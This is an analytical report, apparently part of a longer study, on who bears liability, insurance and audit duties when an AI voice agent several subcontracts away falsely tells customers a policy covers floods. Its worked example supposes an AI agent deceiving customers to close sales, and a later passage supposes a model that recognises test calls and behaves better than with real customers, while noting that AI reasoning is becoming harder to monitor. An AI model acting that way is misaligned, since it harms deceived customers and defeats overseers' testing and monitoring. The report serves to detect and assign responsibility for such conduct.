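The one-year cap in the example may be common in AI contracts. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a cap of 12 months' fees as standard and attributes the finding to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. In that report, *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, Hill and Pocock write more generally that vendors cap their liability and offer limited indemnities, which leaves deployers exposed. Neither source includes a sample of contracts, so they do not show how many vendors use a particular cap.

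In the legal newsletter *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, lawandkoffee claims that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at one month's subscription fees. This more precise figure is even harder to rely on because the newsletter refers to three datasets without naming them or saying how many contracts they contain.

If the reseller and the developer limited their liability to one month's fees instead of a year's, the reseller would owe $3,333 instead of $40,000, and the call centre would bear about $147,000 of the loss instead of $110,000. The insurer would still bear $3.8 million, because the agency's cap would be the same.

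The claims an indemnity covers can matter more than its cap. lawandkoffee also reports that vendors' indemnities, where they exist, usually cover intellectual property claims. Such an indemnity would protect the call centre if the voice agent copied someone's text, but not if it lied about floods.

According to Goryachev, buyers of AI agents now ask for the right to shut an agent down within minutes, logs that record which version of the model acted, and 30 to 60 days' notice before a vendor changes the model. These terms could reduce false promises, and the logs could help prove who broke a contract, but none of the terms raises a liability cap.

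### Liability insurance

A company can also buy insurance against its share of the loss. Suppose the agency has $3 million of liability cover and must pay the first $100,000 of any claim itself. After the telemarketing firm paid its $400,000, the agency would bear $100,000 and its insurance provider $700,000. The insurer would still bear $3.8 million, because the policy covers only what the agency owes, and the agency's contract with the insurer caps that at $1.2 million. If the contract had set the cap at $3 million to match the cover, the insurer would bear only $2 million.

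The agency's policy may not cover AI at all. S&P Global reports that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims about AI, including chatbots. According to Goryachev, insurers added AI exclusions to their 2026 policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine criteria for an insurable risk and had difficulty meeting five more. CSIS considers the most basic problem to be that insurers can't see which models their customers use or how those customers control them.

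A policy with both an AI exclusion and the usual exclusion for deliberate dishonesty could leave the call centre's customers with a good legal claim against a company that can't pay it. If the call centre's manager ordered the false promises, the customers would have their strongest claim for deceit, but the policy might not pay because of the manager's dishonesty. If the voice agent made the false promises without an order, the dishonesty exclusion would not apply, but the AI exclusion might.

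In a report that Gallagher Re published with MIT and Testudo in March 2026 (Mixides, 2026), Hill and Pocock argue that existing policies may not cover losses from invented answers, flawed automated decisions or models whose behaviour changes over time. They conclude that companies need better controls and insurance that explicitly covers AI. Their argument is plausible given the new exclusions, but Testudo provides AI-specific insurance (The Royal Gazette, *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*), so it stands to gain if companies accept the argument.

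New policies are appearing, such as one from the insurer Corgi that Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* announced in May 2026. It is intended to fill gaps in traditional technology cover when AI malfunctions, produces biased output or acts unpredictably. Demand seems strong. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites a survey by Munich Re and ERGO in which 63% of executives wanted to buy insurance against AI risks. The same article warns that insurers may charge extra for uncertainty if they lack independent access to test AI systems.

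Insurers also face the risk that many customers will claim at once. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the concern that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries. If 200 call centres used the reseller's product and an update made it promise flood cover, a company that insured half of them could receive 100 sets of claims from one mistake.

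A new AI policy might still not help the insurer in the example. If the policy covered only AI systems listed on the insurer's application, it would exclude the voice agent, because the insurer didn't know the agent existed. The insurer would need cover for false statements by any person or software selling its policies.

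## Vendor checks and how far down the chain they reach

The insurer can't correct, stop or insure against a voice agent it doesn't know about. Companies try to find out who is working for them through vendor due diligence, also called know-your-vendor checks or third-party risk management. Financial regulators have written the most detailed rules for these checks. An insurer that followed them would learn a good deal about its sales agency but might not find out about the call centre.

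### The usual sequence of checks

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), from three US banking regulators, follows a supplier from planning to termination. The insurer's version might look like this:

1. List every supplier and what it does. The sales agency is on the list.
2. Rank suppliers by the harm they could cause. The agency ranks high because it deals with customers, and the firm that cleans the offices ranks low.
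3. Check the supplier before signing, including its finances, its insurance and how it chooses and supervises its own contractors.
4. Agree contract terms, such as a right to audit, a duty to report complaints and limits on subcontracting.
5. Monitor the supplier's work, complaints and use of subcontractors.
6. Plan how to end the contract, including who will take over the work and who keeps the records.

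The regulators also advise banks to check that the way they pay suppliers does not reward volume or speed without regard for accuracy or the effects on customers. The insurer's commissions do this if they depend only on the number of policies sold.

These checks can fail even with a direct supplier. The guidance acknowledges that some banks have little bargaining power and advises them to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk, find another supplier or do the work themselves. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' concern that banks sometimes get little transparency from the companies that supply their main computer systems.

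### How many contracts each law reaches

The table compares four sets of rules. Two of them are about human rights and the environment, but they differ on how far down a chain a company must look.

| Rules | Who they are for | How far down they reach | What triggers a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance (2023) | Banks; not binding | Direct suppliers, and how those suppliers oversee their subcontractors | The risk that the relationship poses to the bank |
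| EU financial resilience regulation (DORA) | Financial firms, including most insurers | All subcontractors that underpin the service | A digital service that supports a critical or important function |
| German supply chain act | Companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | Direct suppliers routinely; indirect suppliers at any level once triggered | Substantiated knowledge of a possible violation |
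| EU due diligence directive, as amended | Very large companies, from July 2029 | Any level of the chain that the directive covers | Signs that harm is especially likely and severe there |

#### The US banking guidance

Some banks took the regulators' first draft to mean they should assess every subcontractor. They objected that they had no contract with those companies or leverage over them. In the final guidance, the regulators instead ask banks to evaluate how a supplier manages its own subcontractors. They also suggest contracts that require the supplier to notify the bank or get its consent before subcontracting, and that let the bank leave without penalty if the supplier doesn't.

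If the insurer followed this guidance, it would ask the agency how it supervises telemarketing firms. Even if the agency had an excellent policy and applied it, the telemarketing firm could still deceive it about who makes the calls.

The regulators proposed a looser replacement in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposal would drop the category of "critical activities" and accept that banks might not keep extensive lists of low-risk suppliers. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. According to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), comments are open until 16 December, and the regulators will withdraw the existing guidance only when the new text is final.

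#### DORA

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is binding and goes further down the chain. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets out its detailed rules on subcontracting. Before a financial firm signs a contract for a digital service that supports a critical or important function, it must decide whether the supplier may subcontract that service. The supplier must be able to identify every subcontractor. Each subcontractor must give the financial firm and its regulators the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does.

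The supplier must also tell the financial firm in advance about material changes to its subcontracting. It can make them only if the firm approves or doesn't object within the notice period. If the supplier goes ahead despite an objection, the firm can end the contract.

Regulators drafted an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), but the European Commission removed it because it went beyond what the law authorised. Bird & Bird's *Final RTS on Subcontracting under DORA has been published* reports that the regulators accepted the Commission's changes. A financial firm can therefore leave much of the monitoring to its supplier, but it keeps final responsibility for complying with DORA.

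DORA's approach would suit the flood calls well, but it probably doesn't cover them. If the insurer had licensed the voice agent directly, and selling policies counted as a critical or important function, the insurer would have had to ask about the developer behind the reseller. But in the example, the insurer bought sales services from an agency and the call centre bought the software, so the insurer could argue that it never bought a digital service.

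#### Germany's supply chain act

German companies must routinely look for human rights and environmental risks in their own business and at their direct suppliers. They must examine an indirect supplier only when they have "substantiated knowledge", meaning concrete indications of a possible violation there. They must then analyse the risk, take preventive measures and draw up a plan to end or reduce the violation.

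Suppose a similar law covered deception. The insurer would have no duty to look beyond its agency before anyone complained. After fifty complaints about promises of flood cover, it would have to trace the calls, whether they came from the second company in the chain or the tenth. This rule keeps routine costs down, but it takes effect only after customers have lost money, and a company may prefer not to learn anything that would trigger the duty.

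The act partly remedies that in two ways. Companies must run a complaints procedure that is also open to people affected by indirect suppliers. If a company arranges its contracts abusively to avoid its duties, the act treats an indirect supplier as a direct one. An insurer couldn't escape such a rule by putting a shell company between itself and the call centre.

Enforcement has weakened since the act came into force. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) reports that the economics ministry told the enforcement authority in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations. A government bill would abolish the annual reports and reduce the grounds for fines. *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), notes that the basic duties would remain. Campaigners were still lobbying against the bill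 on 29 June 2026, according to CorA-Netzwerk's *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026).

#### The EU's due diligence directive

The EU amended its directive on human rights and environmental harm in February 2026. The European Commission had wanted to limit companies' duties to direct business partners. Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* explains that the final text instead requires companies to use reasonably available information to find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe, and then examine those areas in depth. Companies don't have to map their whole supply chain. If several areas are equally risky, they may start with direct partners, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

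This method doesn't depend on a complaint. An insurer applying it to deception might reason that commission-paid sales calls for a product full of exclusions are an obvious place to look for false promises, and it would start there even if the callers were three contracts away. Grabosch (2026), in a legal opinion published by a campaign for supply chain laws, argues that Germany must change its act because the directive requires companies to address risks beyond their direct suppliers.

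EU countries have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and most duties apply a year later (EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026)). Even then, the directive is unlikely to reach an insurer's sales chain. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) reports that the amendment removed any prospect of reviewing the exclusion for regulated financial firms.

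None of the four covers the flood calls. The US guidance is for banks, DORA is for digital services, and neither the German act nor the directive is about misleading sales.

### When regulators punished the company at the top

In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business $35 million over discarded computer equipment. The business had hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data. A specialist was supposed to wipe the devices, but the mover switched to a company Morgan Stanley had never vetted. Thousands of devices were resold, some still holding customers' data, and some reached an internet auction site.

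Morgan Stanley had chosen a contractor and approved a plan, but it didn't monitor the work properly and so missed the change of subcontractor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators behind the 2023 guidance, had already fined the company $60 million in 2020, partly for failing to assess the risks of subcontracting.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by SABIS, a company in the same group. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers. The system failed at once, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble with their accounts. TSB had asked SABIS to confirm that it was ready. SABIS based its answer on assurances from its suppliers, but some of those assurances described work the suppliers expected to do, not work they had finished. In December 2022 two UK regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million,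 and one of them later fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

The regulators punished Morgan Stanley and TSB for their own poor oversight, so they didn't need to show that either company had authorised the subcontractors. In *Hossfeld*, by contrast, the lack of authority protected Allstate. But the Morgan Stanley and TSB cases didn't involve deceptive selling, and both companies had specific duties to protect customer data or manage suppliers. A similar penalty for the insurer would need a similar duty.

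### AI that comes through a supplier

Financial supervisors have started to apply these ideas to AI. In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, a group that probably includes the voice agent. Under the opinion, insurers are responsible for the AI systems they use, whether they built or bought them. The insurer could still dispute whether it "used" a system licensed by a call centre several contracts away.

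New York's financial regulator also published guidance on service providers in 2025. According to the National Law Review, the guidance covers checks before signing, contract terms and monitoring, and lists AI among the technologies that increase companies' exposure to suppliers. It mainly addresses cybersecurity, so a voice agent could meet every recommendation and still misdescribe a policy.

US banking regulators left a larger gap when they revised their guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty model, in April 2026. The new version discusses how to validate vendors' products, according to Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026). But it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank can therefore consult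 the guidance about a vendor's conventional credit-scoring model but not its voice agent. The general guidance on suppliers still applies to the vendor.

A supplier can also add AI to a service after the customer has checked it. In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, the risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey recommends contract terms and exit plans for this. In the insurer's case, a call centre could replace its staff with software a month after the agency approved it, and a check that asked only about staff training would then be out of date.

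Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary and recommends four things:

- assess the risks in advance and limit what an agent can do
- make people meaningfully accountable for it
- use technical controls throughout its life
- give users the information they need to use it responsibly

The framework also recommends dividing responsibilities clearly among the companies that build, supply and deploy an agent. This would help the call centre negotiate with the reseller, for instance over who tests a new version. It would help the insurer less, because the insurer has no contract with either of them.

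### Why checking only the next company loses information

Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the voice agent, and the new version is more willing to make false promises. For the insurer to hear of the change, the news has to pass through five links: developer to reseller, reseller to call centre, call centre to telemarketing firm, telemarketing firm to agency, and agency to insurer. If each link passes it on 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches the insurer is

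0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

Every company in this chain does fairly well when judged by a check that covers only the next layer. The agency reports four out of five of the changes it hears about, which might satisfy the insurer's auditors. The insurer still misses two out of three changes because omissions accumulate along the chain. If each link passed on 95% of changes, the insurer would hear of about 77%. To hear of 90%, it would need each link to pass on about 98%.

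Delays also add up. If the developer gives 30 days' notice of a new model, and each of the four companies in between takes ten days to forward it, the insurer gets the notice on day 40, ten days after the new model started talking to customers.

The calculation doesn't account for how a message can change as it is passed along. "We are replacing the model" may become "routine maintenance" by the time a salesperson at the agency writes to the insurer. The assurances TSB received had passed through only one intermediary, and they already failed to distinguish work that was finished from work that was only planned.

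It also treats every link as equally honest, which overstates the insurer's chance of hearing about a change. The telemarketing firm has hidden the call centre, and it can hardly report a change to the call centre's software without revealing that the call centre exists. If the firm reports nothing, the insurer's chance is zero, however reliable the other four links are.

Skipping links helps more than improving them slightly. If the reseller told the insurer directly, the news would pass through only two links, and the chance of it reaching the insurer would rise to 0.8², or 64%. To do that, the reseller would need to know whose policies its software was selling.

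### Flow-down clauses, approvals and registers

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. DORA's inspection rights work similarly. The insurer might require that "no AI system may describe our policy without our written approval" and that every subcontract repeat the requirement. If the clause also gives the insurer direct rights against each subcontractor, the insurer can ask the call centre for information without going through the agency and the telemarketing firm.

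The clause only works if each company copies it into its next contract. A firm that is hiding a subcontractor has little reason to copy it, and the developer may refuse to accept it. In the earlier example, the reseller pays the developer $10,000 a year, and a developer is unlikely to accept audits by an unknown insurer for that amount. The insurer might do better to ask for things the developer can give everyone, such as public notice of model changes.

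A right to approve subcontractors deals more directly with the secret handover. The telemarketing firm would have to name the call centre before passing on the calls, and the insurer could ask whether people or software would make them. But the number of companies to approve grows quickly. An insurer with 40 agencies, each using three telemarketing firms that each use two call centres, would have 240 call centres to consider. To keep this manageable, the insurer could rank companies by risk, requiring approval only for those that speak to customers and checking those that use AI most closely.

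Approval could also expose the insurer to vicarious liability, because it could supply the permission that was missing in *Hossfeld*. But records of real checks could support the insurer's defence to the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, and approval would let it catch the false promise before customers lost $5 million.

The third remedy is a register of every AI system that speaks to customers about the insurer's products. Each entry could be short:

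- the company that runs the system
- the product and the version of the model
- what the system may tell customers
- the date of the last change
- a person to contact when something goes wrong

A register based only on what the agency reports would omit the call centre. To encourage companies to register, the insurer could pay commission only when an application identifies the person or AI system that made the sale. The telemarketing firm would then have to reveal the call centre, lie on every application or go unpaid. Because it might lie, the insurer would still need to compare the register with tests and logs of actual calls.

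All three remedies burden small firms most, because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose an independent check of a company's sales systems costs $15,000 a year. That is 1.25% of the agency's $1.2 million in annual fees, but 10% of the call centre's $150,000. Some call centres would drop the work, and others might be tempted to hide their software.

Shared certification could reduce the cost, since a firm would go through one check instead of answering a different questionnaire from each customer. The law firm Clark Hill describes plans for BISDO, a US organisation that would issue certificates any bank could use and would particularly help small banks with limited resources. For AI, a certificate would need to expire when the model changed, because a check done in January is little evidence of how a voice agent behaves after it receives a new model in March.

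*Omnibus I*, a German-language analysis by the think tank cep of the EU's original 2025 proposal, argues that relief for smaller companies under supply chain law shifts the bureaucracy to larger ones. A similar shift may be right for the flood calls, because the insurer collects the premiums and can spread the cost of checking over all its policies. It could pay for the independent check itself and ask the call centre only to complete the register entry and report changes directly.

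## What a deployer could audit

An auditor could examine the voice agent's instructions, its recorded calls or its makers' tests, but no single company holds all three. The call centre, which deploys the agent, can check its own instructions and recordings at any time. The insurer would have to request them through the agency and the telemarketing firm, which is hiding the call centre.

### Who holds the evidence

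| Holder | What an auditor could inspect | What it would reveal about the flood-cover statement | What it costs to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | The agent's instructions, sales targets, brochure and recordings | What customers heard, and whether anyone told the agent to say it | Staff time for the call centre; for the insurer, a contract right it doesn't have |
| Reseller | The product's configuration and version history | Whether the built-in script mentions floods, whether the product checks answers against the policy, and which model ran on which date | A support request for basic details; a negotiated contract term for the rest |
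| Developer | Training records and internal tests | Whether the model tends to lie to make a sale, but nothing about this policy | Nothing for published results; private records are probably out of reach for a small customer |
| Insurer | Complaints, cancellations and sales patterns | That something is wrong with a group of sales, even if the insurer doesn't know who made the calls | A few days of an analyst's time |

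The agent's instructions are the quickest thing to check. In an hour, the call centre might find an order to promise flood cover, or a brochure that leaves out the exclusion. But an agent with harmless instructions can still lie, so reading them can't rule out deception. The call centre may also see only some of the instructions, because the reseller may add its own to every call.

The reseller's version history is most useful alongside the recordings. Suppose the reseller switched to a new model on 1 March and the first false promise was on 3 March. The timing suggests the new model was the cause. But if the call centre had also raised its sales target on 2 March, a deployer couldn't tell from the dates alone which change was responsible. The reseller would need to run the same test calls on the old model with the new target.

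The developer's tests could help the reseller choose a model, but they would not show how the voice agent describes this policy, because that also depends on the reseller's script and the call centre's brochure. The call centre would learn more about the agent's descriptions from a few hundred test calls than from the training records, and the calls would cost much less than hiring specialists to interpret those records.

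The insurer can spot a problem using only its own records. Suppose 4% of its customers normally cancel in the first 14 days, after reading the policy. Among 1,000 policies sold through one agency, it would expect about 40 cancellations, and chance would rarely push the number above 55. If 90 customers cancel, the insurer has good reason to ring some of them and ask why. Unusually high sales in flood-prone areas would be another warning sign.

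The insurer could also ask new customers whether they think their policy covers floods. Some will wrongly say yes no matter who sold them the policy, so the insurer would need to compare agencies. If 10% of other agencies' customers make this mistake and 40% of this agency's customers do, the sales calls are a likely cause. The survey would also let the insurer correct the mistake before a flood.

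### How many test calls are enough

The call centre could have testers pose as customers and ask the voice agent about floods. Suppose they make 300 calls and hear no false statement. If the agent made a false statement in 1% of such calls, the chance of hearing none in 300 calls would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The call centre can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

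A rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 deceptive calls in a million. If one in 20 of the people deceived bought the policy and later lost $10,000 each in a flood, their losses would total about $5 million. The voice agent could therefore pass this test and still cause the whole loss in the insurer's case.

A tester can estimate how many clean calls are needed by dividing three by the rate they want to rule out. The table assumes each call costs $3 to make and check.

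| Clean test calls | Rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Deceptive calls in a million at that rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 10,000 | $900 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 1,000 | $9,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | $90,000 |

The largest test would cost 60% of the call centre's $150,000 in annual fees. Simulating the customer with software could make it much cheaper, but someone would still have to check the answers.

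If the agent lies in one of the 300 calls, its true rate of lying could be as high as about 1.6%. The call centre should then correct the agent and start a new set of 300, because calls to the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Leaving out the failed tests would be misleading. Even if the agent lied in 1% of calls, about one in 20 sets of 300 calls would contain no lies, by luck, so a reseller that ran 20 sets could well have a clean one to show its customers. An auditor should therefore ask for the results of every set.

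The calculation also assumes that the test calls are a fair sample of real customer calls. Three hundred testers who all ask "Does this cover floods?" may get the same correct answer each time. Real customers might mention a river at the end of the garden, or say they will buy only if they are covered for "everything". The testers need to vary their questions and sometimes sound ready to buy, since a sales target may affect the agent's answers most when a sale is close.

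Test calls could even help the insurer discover the call centre. If the agency supplies the list of people to ring, the insurer could add its own testers' phone numbers. Suppose callers ring 10% of the list. With 50 planted numbers, the chance that at least one tester gets a call is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The tester could then ask who is calling and listen for signs of software, much as Hossfeld pretended to want a quote to find out who was ringing him.

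### Checking real calls

Unlike tests, recordings contain the questions customers actually asked and the answers they relied on, but an auditor can find deception in them only after it has happened.

A random sample of recordings may also contain few relevant calls. If only 5% of customers ask about floods, 300 recordings will include about 15 such calls. If all 15 are clean, the auditor can rule out only deception rates above about 18% in flood calls. To get 300 relevant calls, the auditor would need to sample about 6,000 recordings or search the transcripts for words such as "flood", "river" and "water damage". Searching takes far less work, but it misses calls in which the agent says "You're covered for everything" and nobody uses any of the search words.

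Another AI model could compare every transcript with the policy. In Sumer Vaid's programming experiments, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution. Sales calls may be harder to review, because a misleading omission leaves no false sentence to find. The number of errors also depends on how rare the lies are. For the same number of calls, a hypothetical checker that catches 90% of calls with false statements and wrongly flags 2% of honest calls would make more wrong flags when lies are rarer.

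| In 100,000 calls | If 1% contain a false statement | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a false statement | 1,000 | 10 |
| Caught | 900 | 9 |
| Missed | 100 | 1 |
| Honest calls wrongly flagged | 1,980 | about 2,000 |
| Share of flagged calls that are deceptive | 31% | 0.4% |

If lies are rare, reviewers would listen to more than 200 flagged calls for each one that contains a lie. That is tedious, and they may start to dismiss the flags without listening properly. But at $3 a call, reviewing about 2,000 flagged calls costs $6,000, compared with $300,000 for all 100,000.

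The call centre can measure its checker's error rates in the same way as the voice agent's. It could give the checker 300 transcripts that people have confirmed contain a false statement about cover, and count how many it misses. If the checker misses none, its miss rate for false statements like those is probably below 1%. The call centre should also have people check a sample of the real calls that the checker passed, since otherwise it might never learn about the false statements the checker missed.

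### Why good results may not last

A test result applies to the voice agent as it was on the day of the test. The reseller may later change the model or its script, and the call centre may change the brochure or the sales target. If something changes every month, repeating the 300-call test after each change would cost $10,800 a year. Repeating the 30,000-call test that often would cost more than $1 million a year, about seven times the call centre's annual fees.

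A deployer can spend less on testing by keeping the same version for as long as possible and running the large test only before a major change. Small tests often miss small changes. If an update raises the rate of false promises from zero to 1%, 50 test calls have only about a 40% chance of catching at least one false promise.

A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it does with customers, for example if the testers all ring from the same number, ask about exclusions in the first minute and never buy anything. The call centre should therefore compare the test calls with recordings of real ones. If the agent is honest in every test but lies in 2% of real calls about floods, the tests have failed to catch the problem, whether or not the model recognised them.

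A deployer could in principle read the model's written reasoning to see whether it was treating a call as a test or intended to mislead a customer. But that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A false promise in a call recording is evidence of deception even if the reasoning looks innocent.

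### The *Mobley* order on secret tests

A supplier may already have run the tests a customer wants to see and be entitled to keep them secret. The job applicants suing Workday spent more than a year trying to get its bias tests. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an earlier order in the case, the court considered a request for demographic data on the people in the datasets used to evaluate Workday's models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this. Workday also claimed that its internal audit documents were privileged, meaning legally protected as part of its lawyers' confidential work.

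Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler upheld the claim of privilege in an order filed on 29 May 2026. The applicants had argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts, and that data scientists had written the testing code. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it. Those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking. She therefore protected the test data, code and results.

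Having a lawyer order the tests would not have been enough to make them privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* quotes a passage in which Beeler relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers "curated the data", that the overall purpose was legal advice, not business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had publicly mentioned its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she held that mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed did not waive the privilege.

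A reseller might advertise that it tests its voice agent for false statements but refuse to show the results. Its lawyers would have reason to refuse, because sharing them could weaken legal privilege. Favro, in *AI Governance*, notes that Workday had restricted the material to people who needed it to give legal advice. The call centre should ask for evidence rather than rely on the advertisement.

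A company can still promise to share tests that privilege doesn't cover. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that advises defendants, recommends keeping tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance, and doubts that a company could claim privilege over routine compliance tests after a dispute begins. The call centre could ask for a contract that requires routine tests of statements about cover and lets the call centre see every result. If the reseller later cited good results from its secret tests in its defence, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them.

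Ordinary records are harder to keep secret. Favro describes two other US cases in which courts rejected claims of privilege. One involved 31 documents that a criminal defendant had generated with Anthropic's Claude. In the other, the court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as a business document, although lawyers had apparently helped develop it. A call centre that tests its voice agent as part of its normal work should therefore expect that deceived customers could obtain the results in a lawsuit. Some companies might respond by not testing, but then they could not show that they had taken care.

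#### Records that belong to someone else

The applicants also asked Workday for data about people who had applied to its customers. Beeler refused the request because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data from its customers on demand. Workday's contracts restricted disclosure and let customers go to court to prevent it. According to Maatman and colleagues, some of the other companies the applicants had demanded data from told them to ask Workday instead.

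The flood customers could end up in the same position. If the call recordings are on the reseller's servers, the reseller might say they belong to the call centre, which might refer the customers back to the reseller. A contract could prevent this by stating who must keep the recordings and who can demand them. If the insurer had the right to demand them, it could check calls whenever it liked. But the customers might then get the recordings through the insurer, so its lawyers may advise against having that right.

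Beeler did order Workday to give the applicants records connected with two federal agencies that deal with job discrimination, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring and the records could bear on what it knew. By similar reasoning, if the reseller used the same voice agent to sell its own software, complaints about those calls might help show that it knew the agent made false promises.

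On 24 June, District Judge Rita Lin left the order in place. Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company with worse records of its lawyers' involvement could lose the same argument.

### Logs and agent identity

A recording captures what the voice agent said but not which documents it had opened or what another AI agent had told it. A fuller log of one call might contain these entries:

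- 14:02: The voice agent starts the call. The entry gives the product version, the model version and the full instructions.
- 14:04: The agent opens the page of exclusions.
- 14:06: The agent tells the customer that the policy covers floods.
- 14:09: The agent enters "flood excluded" on the application form.

These entries would be strong evidence that the agent was not repeating an outdated brochure. If the agent had asked another company's quotation agent about floods, the log would need to include the question and the reply. Srinivasan writes that such exchanges are usually hard to reconstruct at present, and proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between AI agents. Each record would identify the agent that acted and the company that built it, and include the instructions the agent received and what it produced.

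Companies can share logs more easily if they record events in the same format. According to Srinivasan, the OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for tracing an agent's actions, tool use and decision points. If the voice agent and the quotation agent both followed them, an investigator could put their records in order without converting formats. But the conventions don't require anyone to keep a log, and a log that follows them can still lack the crucial entry.

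The call centre also needs to keep its logs long enough for customers to discover a deception. A customer who buys the policy in March may not discover the exclusion until a flood in November. If the call centre deletes logs after six months, the record of that sale will be gone by September. The call centre could also alter the logs, so it would help to send a copy to an independent company at the time of each call.

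If an agent gives a false name, neither a recording nor a log proves which company was behind it. Srinivasan argues that even perfect logging cannot connect a harmful action to the responsible company without a reliable way to identify agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026 and made identity a research priority. It has published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to AI agents. This work is at an early stage, and there is no finished NIST standard that the call centre could follow to solve the problem.

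If such a standard existed, each voice agent could have a digital credential that links it to the company running it, and the insurer's system could reject applications from agents it didn't recognise. The telemarketing firm might get around this by lending its credential to the call centre. The insurer would then have the wrong name for the caller, but it would have a record connecting the telemarketing firm to every sale.

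### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could see more than a customer can, because the developer may let the auditor examine confidential records. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety". They also agreed to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls, and to have minimum standards for these in place by 31 January 2027.

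The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. A call centre choosing a voice product in January shouldn't assume that an audit will be ready by then.

The call centre may also learn little about sales calls from the audits. The White House said the planned controls should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model could meet that standard and still promise flood cover. The auditors will examine the developer's work, not the reseller's script or the call centre's sales target. If the reseller used a model from another company, such as DeepSeek, whose model lied often on KnownLieBench, the audits would not cover it.

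In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Even a thorough audit before deployment can't replace monitoring the voice agent's calls, because the call centre can change the agent's instructions the next day.

An audit of the voice product itself would be more useful to the call centre. The auditor would need the reseller's full instructions, the version history and all the test results, including failures. The report should name the version it covers. If the reseller chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a lenient one, so it would be better for the insurer or a group of call centres to choose the auditor and share the cost.

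### Which checks to do first

A small firm, such as the call centre, should start with evidence it already has:

1. **Compare the agent's instructions and brochure with the full policy.** This takes an afternoon and could prevent the false promise before the first call. If the call centre doesn't have the policy, it should get a copy before selling anything.
2. **Search the recordings for questions about exclusions.** Someone should listen to every matching call in the first week, when a problem is most likely to be new, and to a sample each month after that.
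3. **Make 300 varied test calls before launch and after each major change.** At $900 a time, this should catch common lies, though not rare ones.
4. **Give one person the job of reading complaints the same day.** That person also needs the power to switch the agent off.
5. **Ask the reseller for the model's version, notice of changes and routine test results.** This comes last because the reseller may refuse, whereas the call centre can do the other checks alone.

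A large firm, such as the insurer, can afford more checks. It should begin with the ones that could reveal a seller it doesn't know about:

1. **Compare complaints, early cancellations and sales in flood-prone areas across sellers.** The insurer already has the data and doesn't need anyone's permission.
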